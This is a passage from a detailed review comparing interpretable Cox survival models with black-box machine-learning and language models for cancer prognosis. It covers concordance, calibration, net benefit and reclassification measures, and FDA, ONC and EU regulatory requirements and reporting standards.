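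On the clinical variables, the Cox model scored 0.050 higher than the network. Nguyen and colleagues warn that model type does not explain the whole difference, because they fitted the Cox model to 227 patients and the network to 152, using the other 75 to decide when to stop training. The scores also varied by about 0.04 from split to split.

The network scored higher than the Cox model by 0.033 on slides and by 0.025 on slides combined with text. This fits the expectation that flexible models have a larger advantage on raw images, although the models also differed in how they chose and combined patches. The best network, which used slides, clinical data and mutations, still scored 0.030 lower than the Cox model with seven clinical variables.

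The conversion of the clinical variables and mutations into text may explain this. It reduced the Cox model's C-index from 0.652 to 0.538, so the combined network started from a poor version of the clinical data. The benchmark has no model that combines the original clinical numbers with the slides. Wiegrebe and colleagues' review describes a suitable one, a Cox model that takes a network's output for the image as one extra feature. If that model had a C-index of 0.68 in Göttingen, the slides would add about 0.03 beyond the clinical variables, though features a pathologist measured on the same slides might provide the same gain.

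Larger studies suggest that slides can improve predictions. *Multi-modal AI for comprehensive breast cancer prognostication* (2024) describes a test that combines slides with clinical data, developed on 4,659 patients and evaluated on 3,502 others. In 858 patients, its C-index was 0.67, compared with 0.61 for Oncotype DX, a commercial test based on gene activity, though the confidence intervals overlapped. The two tests use different data and different models, so this comparison also cannot separate the value of the slides from that of the network.

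Networks can also learn to recognise where a slide came from. Nguyen and colleagues describe a model for detecting pancreatic cancer that had an AUC of 0.997 on the collections used to build it and 0.668 on another. One of the original collections supplied normal tissue, so the network could do well by telling the collections apart. A Cox model that uses tumour grade and lymph nodes has less opportunity to make this mistake because its inputs don't include the staining or the scanner's colours.

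### Comparing a patient with earlier patients

Prototype models explain a prediction by showing similar cases. *Multimodal Feature Prototype Learning for Interpretable and Discriminative Cancer Survival Prediction* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FeatProto, a prototype model for slides and genetic data. It divides survival time into four intervals. For each interval, it stores 30 or 40 typical examples and five unusual ones, all from training patients whose survival or follow-up ended in that interval.

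An existing deep network condenses a new patient's slides and genes into a list of numbers a. FeatProto compares a with each stored example p using

similarity = 1 / (1 + average of (aᵢ − pᵢ)²)

which equals 1 for a perfect match and approaches 0 as the two move apart. The score for each interval is 0.4 times the average similarity to its examples, plus 0.4 times the similarity to the nearest one, plus 0.2 times the similarity to the centre of the group. If these are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 0.64.

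Jiang and colleagues replaced the last layer of three existing networks with FeatProto and tested them on four cancers. The average C-index of the best network rose from 0.734 to 0.746, and the other two also improved. On these figures, making the last step traceable did not reduce accuracy. But the gain depends on how FeatProto weights its three kinds of similarity. On lung cancer, one network's C-index rose from 0.676 to 0.717 with FeatProto, but was only 0.675 with equal weights. The published weights scored best of the four sets tried.

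The comparison doesn't include a Cox model, but it gives some idea of what the slides add. The best network that used only genetic data averaged 0.686, 0.048 below the best original network that used slides as well. Part of that difference may come from better network designs.

A doctor can use FeatProto to look up the earlier patients behind a prediction and compare their slides and genes with the new patient's. If the matched slide shows a clearly different kind of tumour, the doctor has reason to distrust the prediction. But the doctor cannot see what makes two patients count as similar, because the model compares numbers produced by a deep network. A typical example can also become a blend of several patients, since training keeps moving it towards new ones.

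The probabilities in a traceable prediction can still be wrong. FeatProto converts each interval's score s into a hazard of 1/(1 + exp(−s)). Since s lies between 0 and 1, the hazard lies between 0.50 and 0.73. If the software follows the published formulas, it gives every patient at most a 50 percent chance of surviving the first interval. The C-index, the study's main measure, would not reveal this.

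### A language model that reads reports

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CACSurv*, trained a language model to rank patients from written reports. The reports cover six types of cancer and combine the pathologist's text with clinical and molecular data from The Cancer Genome Atlas. In training, the model read two or three patients' reports at a time and predicted who would die first. Its reward was the share of comparable pairs it ordered correctly, so it was in effect trained to maximise the C-index.

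To score a new patient, the model compares the patient with 40 pairs of patients drawn at random from the training data. If it predicts that the new patient will outlive one of the two in a pair, the patient gets 0.5 for that pair. The final score is the average over all 40 pairs. It shows the patient's position relative to others, not a probability of survival.

The researchers tested all the models on the same patients.

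| Model | Input | Average C-index |
|---|---|---|
| CACSurv | Full reports | 0.722 |
| Larger language model, with no training on these patients | Full reports | 0.680 |
| Best of ten networks that use slides | Slides and molecular data | 0.657 |
| DeepHit | Variables taken from the reports | 0.641 |
| Cox model | Variables taken from the reports | 0.628 |

CACSurv's lead of 0.094 over the Cox model is large, and it came first in all six cancers. DeepHit and the Cox model both used variables taken from the reports, and DeepHit led by only 0.013. CACSurv also had the rest of the text, along with whatever its language model had already learned about cancer. That earlier learning seems to matter a great deal, since the larger language model beat the fitted Cox model without being fitted to any of these patients' outcomes. However, the atlas has been public for years, so the original training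 data of both language models may have included some of these patients and their outcomes. A test on unpublished hospital records would rule that out.

CACSurv also writes out its reasoning. In one published example, it predicts that a patient with stage III disease and cancer growing along the nerves will die sooner than a patient with stage II disease and no sign of such growth. A doctor can check each of these facts against the reports and notice omissions. Here, the model's output mentions that the second patient's cancer had invaded blood or lymph vessels, an unfavourable sign, but leaves this out of the comparison.

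Even when the model's written reasoning is sensible and its facts are correct, the ranking could have come from something else in the text. Researchers could test this by changing a single fact in a report, such as the stage, and checking whether the ranking changes as the stated reasons imply. If the reasoning often cites factors that are missing from the table, such as growth along the nerves, it could also guide the redesign of a Cox model, as SHAP did for Yan and colleagues.

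## What a difference in concordance is worth to a patient

Most of the comparisons so far rest on differences in the C-index, often of only 0.01 or 0.02. Patients, however, receive an estimate of their risk and a treatment decision based on it. The five patients from the first section show how loosely the C-index is connected to either. Suppose each point of the model's score represents a 5 percent risk of dying within two years, and doctors treat anyone whose risk is at least 18 percent.

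| Patient | Stated risk | Treated? | Stated risk, doubled | Treated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | yes | 50% | yes |
| D | 20% | yes | 40% | yes |
| C | 15% | no | 30% | yes |
| B | 10% | no | 20% | yes |
| E | 5% | no | 10% | no |

Doubling every predicted risk leaves the patients in the same order, so the C-index stays at 0.75, but twice as many of them receive treatment. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example using ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, with an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91 but steer even women at extremely high risk away from the more extensive operation.

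### The case against the C-index

Lillelund and colleagues argue that survival researchers often measure the wrong thing. They reviewed 92 papers and judged that about 72 percent used measures that did not fully suit the stated aim, or that relied on assumptions about censoring the researchers neither justified nor corrected for. One team built a model to predict survival in acute lymphoblastic leukaemia and tested it only with Harrell's C-index. Doubling every survival time the model predicted would not have changed its score.

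They also ran an experiment on simulated patients whose true survival times they knew. They fitted the same kind of Cox model throughout and changed only the reason patients dropped out of the study. When dropout was random, the model's true C-index was 0.634 and its true integrated Brier score, which measures the error in its predicted probabilities, was 0.090. When dropout was strongly linked to survival, as when the sickest patients leave a drug trial, the C-index fell only to 0.609, while the Brier score almost tripled to 0.245, though it varied a good deal between runs.

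Those figures use the true survival times, which nobody has in a real study. Scores computed from the censored data differed more from them as the link grew stronger, and could improve while the model got worse. Da Silva and Alvares (2026) repeated the experiment in *The C-index illusion* and found that the error also depended on the software. With a moderately strong link, Uno's C-index was off by 0.135 in one package and by 0.066 in another. Both errors are larger than most of the leads that researchers report for black boxes.

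### What ranking is good for

Lillelund and colleagues also present arguments for the C-index. A researcher who develops a general method has no particular clinical decision in mind, and a ranking score doesn't depend on getting the baseline hazard right. Gains in the C-index also often coincide with gains on other measures. If censoring distorts the score, it does so for both models in a comparison, so the comparison may still be fair. They counter that models trained only to rank did poorly on error and calibration in a reproduction led by Lillelund, and that censoring may distort the two scores unequally if the models make different assumptions about it.

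Van Calster and colleagues view the AUC more favourably. They see no grounds for calling it misleading, because it measures discrimination, as it is meant to. They say every study should report the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the event. But they add that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

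The best argument for the C-index is probably that a poor ranking is harder to repair than poor calibration. If a hospital finds from its own records that a model's predicted risks are all twice as high as they should be, it can halve them. Rescaling can't fix a model that gives patient B, who died at 12 months, a lower risk than patient C, who was still alive at 18. Some decisions, such as who should get the next free intensive care bed, also need only a ranking. So a black box with a clearly higher C-index does have an advantage over a readable model, though its predicted risks may still need correcting against local patients' outcomes before anyone uses them to choose a treatment.

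### Three models from outside medicine

da Silva and Alvares tested in July 2026 whether these problems occur in published models. None of their three cases is medical. The models predict when hard drives fail, when borrowers default on loans and when people stop using online question-and-answer sites. The original papers reported C-indices but no calibration measure or Brier score.

Three of the five hypotheses fixed in advance held. In the clearest result, a Cox model ranked the hard drives almost perfectly, with a C-index of 0.96, but failed a formal test of calibration. It predicted that 12.4 percent would fail within three years, and 14.6 percent did. The test's p-value is tiny because there were about 18,000 drives, but an error of about two percentage points is modest. The researchers checked calibration on the same drives they had used to fit the model.

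Their loan data have a closer parallel in oncology. Some borrowers repay early and can then no longer default, just as a patient who dies of a heart attack can no longer die of cancer. Treating early repayment as ordinary censoring raised the estimated one-year default rate from 20.0 to 22.2 percent overall, and by 3.9 percentage points in the riskiest group. The hypothesis about this effect held only narrowly and would have failed under another reasonable reading of the protocol. It also concerns how default rates are estimated, not the models' own predictions.

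The results did not establish that choosing a model by C-index leads to the wrong choice. On the loan data, the model with the higher C-index (0.656 against 0.650) had the worse Brier score (0.547 against 0.481), but with only two models to compare, the test could not rule out chance. In the other two cases, both measures ranked the models in the same order.

### Two trials, two measures, different winners

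In *Comparison of the Cox Proportional Hazards Model and Random Survival Forest Algorithm*, Graf, Todd and Baksh (2026) examined the same question with medical data, without promoting either method. They started from two randomised trials, one of 312 patients with a chronic liver disease and one of 474 men with advanced prostate cancer. In the prostate trial, the effect of treatment depended on other features, such as whether the cancer had spread to the bones.

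On the real data, the standard forest had better estimates on both measures. In the liver trial, its C-index was 0.855, compared with 0.776 for the Cox model. In the prostate trial, the forest scored 0.660 and the Cox model 0.521, but the forest's confidence interval ran from 0.438 to 0.881, so it could have been worse than guessing. The estimates are also based partly on how well each model fits its own training data, which can favour a flexible method.

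They then simulated patients resembling those in each trial. They trained the models on 100, 200 or 400 patients, tested them on 500 others, and varied the share of censored patients and how the hazard changed over time. The table shows which method performed best in some of these settings.

| Simulated trial | Hazards | Censored | Better C-index | Better integrated Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
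| Liver | Proportional, constant or falling | 30% or 60% | Forest | Forest |
| Liver | Not proportional | 30% | Forest | Cox |
| Liver | Not proportional | 60% | Cox | Cox |
| Prostate | Proportional, constant or falling | 30% | Forest | Cox, slightly |
| Prostate, 400 patients | Proportional, constant or falling | 60% | Cox | Cox |
| Prostate | Not proportional | 30% or 60% | Forest | Forest |

In two of the six rows, the winner depends on the measure. Surprisingly, the Cox model had the better Brier score in the second row, even though the data broke its main assumption. Graf and colleagues attribute such reversals to calibration, which was often considerably worse for the forest. In the second row's setting, the forest's predictions covered too narrow a range. The calibration curves may have helped the Cox model, they caution, because they estimated the curves with Cox regression, but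 the Brier score doesn't have that problem.

The forest also had an advantage, because Graf and colleagues tried six rules for splitting its trees and reported the best alternative whenever it beat the standard one, but used only one version of the Cox model. They left out penalised Cox models, which might have done better with only 100 patients. Reporting only the C-index would have favoured forests more than the Brier scores justify, though the results don't show which method is better in general.

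### Net benefit

Unlike either measure, decision curve analysis takes account of what doctors will do with a prediction, starting from the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. Van Calster and colleagues explain this threshold with an example from ovarian surgery, where doctors often recommend the more extensive operation when the probability of malignancy is at least 10 percent. They therefore accept up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a malignant tumour, and so consider the benefit of a needed operation nine times as large as the harm of an unneeded one.

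The net benefit of a model at threshold t, as Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, gives it, is

NB(t) = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

where n is the number of patients, TP the number treated who would have had the event, and FP the number treated who would not. At a threshold of 10 percent, t/(1 − t) is 1/9, so nine unnecessary treatments cancel one necessary one. A decision curve plots the net benefit over a range of thresholds, because doctors and patients weigh the harms differently. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds from 5 to 40 percent.

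A model has to beat two simple policies, treating nobody and treating everybody. Hoessly shows that it beats treating nobody if the observed event rate among the patients it selects for treatment is above the threshold, and beats treating everybody if the rate among the patients it leaves out is below the threshold. A model that overstates risk can fail the first test because it selects too many low-risk patients, while one that understates risk can fail the second because it leaves out patients who need treatment. When some patients are censored, analysts estimate these rates with Kaplan–Meier curves.

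### A lead of 0.01 among 1,000 patients

The following numbers are invented. Of 1,000 patients who have had surgery, 200 will relapse without further treatment. To keep the arithmetic simple, all the relapses happen at three years and doctors follow everyone else for five, so each comparable pair consists of one patient who relapses and one who doesn't. A Cox model and two neural networks each sort the patients into five groups of 200. The table gives the number of relapses in each group and the model's predicted risk for that group. All three models are perfectly calibrated.

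| Risk group | Cox model | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 4 (2%) | 4 (2%) | 4 (2%) |
| Second | 18 (9%) | 18 (9%) | 10 (5%) |
| Third | 32 (16%) | 32 (16%) | 40 (20%) |
| Fourth | 54 (27%) | 46 (23%) | 54 (27%) |
| Highest | 92 (46%) | 100 (50%) | 92 (46%) |
| **C-index** | 0.765 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| **Net benefit at 10%** | 0.131 | 0.131 | 0.140 |
| **Net benefit at 25%** | 0.061 | 0.067 | 0.061 |

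Each network improves on the Cox model by moving eight patients who will relapse up one group and eight who won't down one group. Network 1 does this between the top two groups and Network 2 between the second and third. Both raise the C-index by exactly 0.01.

If doctors treat patients whose risk of relapse is at least 10 percent, Network 1 changes no treatment decisions, because its sixteen reclassified patients were already above that threshold and still are. Network 2 moves its sixteen patients across the threshold, so doctors treat eight more people who would relapse without treatment and eight fewer who would not. If the treatment prevents a quarter of relapses, that means two fewer relapses per 1,000 patients.

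At a threshold of 25 percent, Network 2 now makes the same decisions as the Cox model. Network 1 estimates the fourth group's risk at 23 percent, just below the threshold, so doctors treat 200 patients instead of 400. This spares 154 people an unnecessary treatment but leaves 46 more relapsing patients untreated. The net gain is small because, at this threshold, one missed patient counts as much as three unnecessary treatments.

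Poor calibration can easily reduce net benefit by more than a 0.01 lead in C-index adds. Suppose Network 1 halved all its predicted risks. Its C-index would still be 0.775, but the third group's predicted risk would fall to 8 percent, below the 10 percent threshold, and doctors would no longer treat that group. The net benefit would fall to 0.118, below that of the Cox model. In a real case, the update of PREDICT moved many patients into the low-risk group but barely changed the AUC, which measures only ranking.

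### A net reclassification index of 0.311

Some researchers report the net reclassification index, which seems to count such moves directly. In *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Disease-Free Survival in Breast Cancer*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared Cox regression with five machine-learning methods for predicting survival without relapse, using the records of 1,231 women treated at a hospital in Zhenjiang, China. They chose XGBoost, which had a net reclassification index of 0.311 relative to the Cox model at five years (95 percent confidence interval 0.172 to 0.458).

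Enserro and Miller (2025), in *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*, define the index as

NRI = [P(up | event) − P(down | event)] + [P(down | no event) − P(up | no event)]

"Up" means that the new model puts a patient in a higher risk category than the old one did. The index adds two proportions with different denominators, so an index of 0.311 doesn't mean that the new model correctly reclassified 31 percent of patients. In the invented example, with one cut-off at 10 percent, Network 2 moves up 8 of the 200 patients who relapse and moves down 8 of the 800 who don't. Its index is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. Network 1's index is 0.

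A second version of the index has no categories and counts any rise or fall in stated risk, however small. Network 1 scores 0.34 on this version. It raises the stated risk of everyone in its highest group from 46 percent or less to 50 percent, and lowers that of everyone in its fourth group to 23 percent. All 400 patients count as reclassified, though only sixteen changed groups. Network 2 scores 0.19, even though it is the only one of the two that improves decisions at the 10 percent threshold. Chen and colleagues name no risk categories, so their index may be of this kind. If so, a value of 0.311 could arise without any change in treatment.

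Enserro and Miller review evidence that the version of the index without categories can be large even when the new information is useless, and that adding the results for the two groups of patients can hide harm to one of them. Critics also doubt that the index is valid for poorly calibrated models. Defenders reply that standard fitting methods automatically make a model's average prediction correct, but this holds only for the patients used to fit the model. *A confidence ellipse for the Net Reclassification Improvement* describes doubts about the significance tests, because even values below 0.01 can be statistically significant.

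Large values are also common. *A methodology review on the incremental prognostic value of computed tomography biomarkers*, which covers heart disease, found a median of 0.249 and a maximum of 0.785 for the version with categories. The number of cut-offs affected the result. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* recommends checking whether the moves are accurate by comparing predicted and observed risks among the patients who change category.

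The other scores in the breast cancer study are less striking. The external patients were 304 women from The Cancer Genome Atlas.

| Model | C-index, training | C-index, same hospital | C-index, external | Integrated Brier score, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox model | 0.739 | 0.754 | 0.707 | 0.055 |
| CoxBoost | 0.794 | 0.765 | 0.749 | 0.051 |
| Random survival forest | 0.771 | 0.752 | 0.728 | 0.057 |
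| XGBoost | 0.808 | 0.784 | 0.750 | 0.055 |

XGBoost's concordance was 0.043 higher than the plain Cox model's on the external patients, but their Brier scores were the same. CoxBoost, which is readable in its usual form, came within 0.001 of XGBoost's concordance and had the best Brier score. The plain Cox model that Chen and colleagues published leaves out chemotherapy, apparently because it was not significant by itself, although it was among XGBoost's main predictors. If that was the model in the comparison, part of XGBoost's lead comes from the omission of chemotherapy. The decision curves also crossed, so XGBoost did not have the highest net benefit at every threshold.

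None of these models should be used to choose a treatment. Their inputs include the treatments each woman received, and Chen and colleagues warn against using their simpler risk score to recommend more or less treatment.

### Confidence intervals and new hospitals

On the external patients, the confidence interval for the C-index was 0.654 to 0.843 for XGBoost and 0.584 to 0.819 for the Cox model. XGBoost's lead of 0.043 is less than a quarter of the width of either interval, and a lead of 0.01 would be about a twentieth. As with AsymMirai and Mirai, the overlap doesn't show that the models are equally good. A confidence interval for the difference in C-index would be more informative, but the article doesn't report one.

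Scaling from the Scottish study of falls, as in the earlier estimate for the osteosarcoma trial, suggests that a test set needs roughly 170 events to bring the uncertainty in a difference in concordance down to 0.01. Even then, a true difference of 0.01 would reach statistical significance only about half the time, and comparing a black box with a Cox model probably requires more events. Many of the cancer studies described earlier had fewer than 170 deaths in their test sets.

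Concordance also falls by more than 0.01 when models are applied to new patients. All six models in the breast cancer study scored between 0.016 and 0.067 lower on the external patients than on held-out patients from the same hospital. The drop was 0.034 for XGBoost and 0.047 for the Cox model. Some of the drop reflects a change in measurements, since the external data recorded gene activity instead of the protein tests used in Zhenjiang. A hospital that adopts a published model may face similar mismatches.

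Such a drop does not necessarily erase a lead, because it affects both models. XGBoost's lead over the Cox model grew from 0.030 at the original hospital to 0.043 outside it. But its lead over CoxBoost shrank from 0.019 to 0.001, so a hospital that had given up a readable model for that advantage would have gained almost no concordance among the external patients.

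## What regulators and reporting standards ask for

As of December 2026, no American or European law requires a prognostic model for cancer to be interpretable. Regulators require developers to disclose what a model is for, which data it uses and how well it has performed, and a company can disclose all of this about a neural network. An interpretable model may still face fewer legal requirements. The United States exempts some software from regulation if doctors can check the basis of its advice, and a simple regression may fall outside Europe's AI law altogether. But under the American rules, the type of data a model uses often matters more than whether it is interpretable.

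### The American test for decision-support software

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software that helps doctors diagnose or treat disease can be a device. In 2016, Congress exempted some of this software. The FDA's final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains how the agency interprets the exemption but is not legally binding. Innolitics, a consultancy, transcribed the 29 January version in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), which lists the four conditions software must meet to be exempt.

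1. It does not process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern such as a heart trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

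Suppose a hospital gives its oncologists a nomogram, a chart or calculator that converts a regression into points, based on a Cox model with age, tumour size, grade and the number of affected lymph nodes. A pathologist has already examined the slide and recorded the grade. The FDA treats findings in a professional's report as medical information, so the nomogram meets the first two conditions. A deep network that analyses the slide image fails the first condition, because the guidance lists pathology among its examples of medical images, and failing one condition is enough to make the software a device.

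| Condition | Cox nomogram | Random survival forest with the same features | Deep slide model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No images or signals | Meets it | Meets it | Fails |
| Medical information | Meets it | Meets it | Fails |
| Recommends without directing | Unclear, but the FDA may not enforce the device rules | Same as the nomogram | Probably fails |
| Doctor can review the basis | Easy to meet | Depends on what the developer discloses | Cannot rescue the model |

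The first condition applies to interpretable models too. AsymMirai, the mammogram model that shows radiologists where the two breasts differ most, fails it, as does the opaque Mirai. A two-term Cox model would also fail it if software measured either term from a slide.

Software that uses molecular data may be a device or may be exempt. The FDA counts genetic sequences and files of genetic variants as patterns, so software that interprets them is a device. But one of its examples of exempt software lets a doctor enter the result of an authorised test for a lung cancer mutation and then lists approved treatments. A Cox model that needs two or three mutations from a laboratory report might therefore be exempt, while a network that uses the whole sequencing file would not. Sparse models have a practical advantage because a laboratory can report five measurements as separate results but not 90,000.

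### What the guidance says about risk scores

A nomogram outputs a probability, which makes the third condition difficult to meet. Under the 2022 version of the guidance, a risk score for a specific disease generally failed this condition because the FDA regarded such a score as a specific output rather than support for a decision. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the 2022 version drew criticism.

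The 2026 version is more lenient. Software that gives a single specific output still fails the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Two of its examples are risk scores. One predicts cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The other estimates the risk of death within 90 days and within a year of a lung transplant, based on clinical characteristics and published evidence, to help doctors and patients plan.

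The transplant example is the closest to a cancer nomogram, but the FDA would still regulate that tool if it used medical images, genomic data or other sources that are not well understood and accepted for that purpose. The agency would also regulate the cardiovascular score if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours, though few decisions about chemotherapy after surgery are that urgent.

None of the examples is a cancer survival model, so a nomogram's developer has to argue by analogy. The analogy is imperfect because a survival estimate does not always leave only one appropriate option. For example, treating and not treating are both reasonable for a woman with an expected benefit from chemotherapy of 4 percentage points, which is between the Cambridge doctors' thresholds. The FDA can also change the leniency without new legislation, because it is a statement of how the agency intends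 to use its powers. Software that advises patients or carers directly remains a device, so a nomogram on a website for patients would not qualify for the exemption.

### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

The fourth condition comes closest to requiring an interpretable model. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating the software's purpose and intended patients, identifying its inputs, and describing in plain language the general method, the data it is based on and the validation results. It also recommends that the software show relevant information about the individual patient, including any missing inputs. These recommendations apply "regardless of the complexity of the software", and the FDA lists AI among the methods a developer might summarise, so a random survival forest could meet the condition.

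In one example, software reads a patient's record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and told doctors its purpose, its intended patients and its overall performance. The FDA would still treat it as a device because doctors could not tell which information it used, whether the validation data were independent of the training data and resembled their own patients, or which key variables had influenced a recommendation.

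In a nomogram, those key variables are the terms of the weighted sum, so identifying them takes no extra work. PREDICT's screen, for instance, could display how much a woman's tumour grade adds to her score. A forest needs a post-hoc method such as SHAP to produce a similar list, and the guidance does not specify whether such a list is good enough. Two such methods can disagree about the same model, so a developer could follow the FDA's recommendation and still show doctors variables that the model hardly uses.

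A model that fails the test can still reach patients if its developer satisfies the FDA's requirements for devices, which are about safety and effectiveness. The FDA has authorised many devices that contain neural networks.

### The federal transparency rule for health records

A separate rule covers predictive tools that come with electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, developers have had to give users 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supply. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists many of them, including who developed and funded the tool, its intended and out-of-scope uses, its training and test data, and whether it uses specific demographic data.

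A black box could meet all of these requirements. But they did address Rudin's complaint that people who use an opaque score may not know what it leaves out, since an oncologist could at least have looked up whether a score took account of the patient's general health.

HTI-5, ONC's final rule *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), withdraws the source attributes. It also ends the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, including the duty to monitor them as conditions change, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, as GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* confirms.

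Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) sets out ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the descriptions, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and ONC regards the safety of algorithms as a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some argued that the descriptions were always mainly for the hospital staff who buy tools and check their safety, rather than for clinicians. The California Attorney General (2026) compared them to a nutrition label. ONC had proposed to scrap 34 of its 60 certification criteria and in the end scrapped only 14, but it still dropped the source attributes.

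Nonalgorithmic slightly overstates the change when it concludes that the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal protection for tools outside FDA review. Vendors still have a reason to disclose much of the same information, because a vendor that hides a tool's inputs or validation may fail the FDA's fourth condition, which would make the tool a device. But the FDA does not check exempt software before it goes on sale, so a hospital that wants the information reliably will have to require it in the purchase contract, as Nonalgorithmic recommends.

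A hospital can read the inputs and weights of a published nomogram, but the formula doesn't show who the training patients were or how the model performed elsewhere.

### European device law

The European Union's 2017 Medical Device Regulation counts software for the prediction or prognosis of disease as a medical device. Unlike American law, it does not exempt software whose advice a doctor can check, so a nomogram that a company sells for treatment decisions is a device in Europe even if every weight is public.

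The regulation classifies software by the harm a bad decision could do. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in at least class IIa. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. Read literally, this could put a chemotherapy calculator in class III, whether it uses a Cox model or a neural network, because a woman who forgoes treatment after a falsely low estimate may die. From class IIa upwards, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the product before it is sold. A slide model would normally come under a sister regulation for tests on patient samples, which would also require assessment by a notified body.

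### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if device law requires a notified body to assess it. Nearly every commercial model that guides cancer treatment is high-risk under this rule, provided it counts as AI.

A Cox model may not count as an AI system under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude some systems based on linear or logistic regression, reasoning that they do not go beyond basic data processing. Cox regression is closely related to both, so the developer of a nomogram could argue that the Act does not apply. Relying on that argument would be risky, because the guidelines are not binding and the Act defines AI broadly enough to include systems that infer from their inputs how to generate predictions. Even if the argument succeeded, the nomogram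 would still have to comply with medical device law, while a random survival forest built on the same features would have to comply with both device law and the Act.

Three of the Act's articles bear on interpretability.

- **Article 13** requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Instructions must cover accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance in particular groups of people. They have to describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", which implies that lawmakers expected some high-risk systems to have no such ability.
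- **Article 14** requires human oversight. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much. The article mentions interpretation tools as an aid but does not prescribe any.
- **Article 86** gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that seriously affect them. It covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring.

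Medical devices are classed as high-risk by a route other than Annex III, so a patient whose oncologist follows a survival model ordinarily has no right to an explanation under Article 86. The right could apply if a public authority used the model to decide who was eligible for a health service, because Annex III includes such decisions. Even then, the patient could ask about the model's role and the main elements of the decision, but not for the model's formula.

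Lawyers can reasonably disagree about how much Article 13 requires. The more natural reading is that a doctor has to know what a predicted survival of 56 percent means, for which patients it is reliable and how large its errors tend to be. A calibration plot shows much of that for any kind of model. One could argue for a stricter reading, on the grounds that nobody can interpret the prediction without knowing what produced it.

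None of these duties applies to a cancer model yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, which it adopted on 8 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the law came into force on 27 July. The start date for the uses in Annex III moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For products under EU safety law, including medical devices, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would go further and move medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk duties do not apply directly.

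### Professional standards

Three sets of professional standards are more specific than the law about what a good prognostic model needs. The American Joint Committee on Cancer (AJCC), which maintains a widely used tumour staging system, published criteria in 2016 for the risk models it would endorse. A model must meet 13 requirements and avoid three grounds for exclusion. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, lists 27 items that researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model, whether it is a regression or a neural network. The table compares the items most relevant to choosing between readable and black-box models.

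| Subject | AJCC criteria | TRIPOD+AI |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Enough detail to implement it, or free access | Formula, code, software file or online interface, with any restrictions on use |
| Inputs | Known at the starting point and defined well enough for others to use | Definition of each one, and how and when it was measured |
| Discrimination | A measure is compulsory | Results with confidence intervals |
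| Calibration | Compulsory, on external patients | Measures and plots, with the reasons for choosing them |
| External validation | Compulsory | Not compulsory, but the report must describe the test data |
| Number of events | Too few in the validation data rules a model out | An explanation of the study's size |

A researcher can follow TRIPOD+AI fully and still report a poor model, which the AJCC would not endorse. PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps reviewers judge the quality of a study. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, grouped under participants and data, predictors, outcome, and analysis. For example, reviewers check whether enough patients had the event and whether the researchers guarded against overfitting.

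None of the three requires a person to be able to follow how the model reaches its prediction. The AJCC would accept a neural network on a free website but reject a simple points score whose owner keeps the points secret.

Some of the black boxes described earlier would fail the AJCC's criteria for reasons unrelated to their opacity. The AJCC endorses only models that predict a probability of survival or of death from the disease. CACSurv, the language model that ranks patients from written reports, doesn't predict one. The forest in the small prostate cancer study from Brunei would fail on the number of events and on external validation, and so would the study's Cox model.

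### How well oncology studies comply

Studies often do not follow reporting standards on the items that would let others test a model. Two reviewers checked 45 machine-learning studies of cancer published between February 2024 and January 2025, a third of them on prognosis. Using the TRIPOD+AI checklist, they found that 93 percent of the studies gave no details about access to their code, 93 percent did not compare the key predictors in the development and evaluation data, and only 4 percent reported whether performance varied between settings or groups. Using another checklist, CREMLS, they found that 98 percent did not explain how the sample size was calculated.

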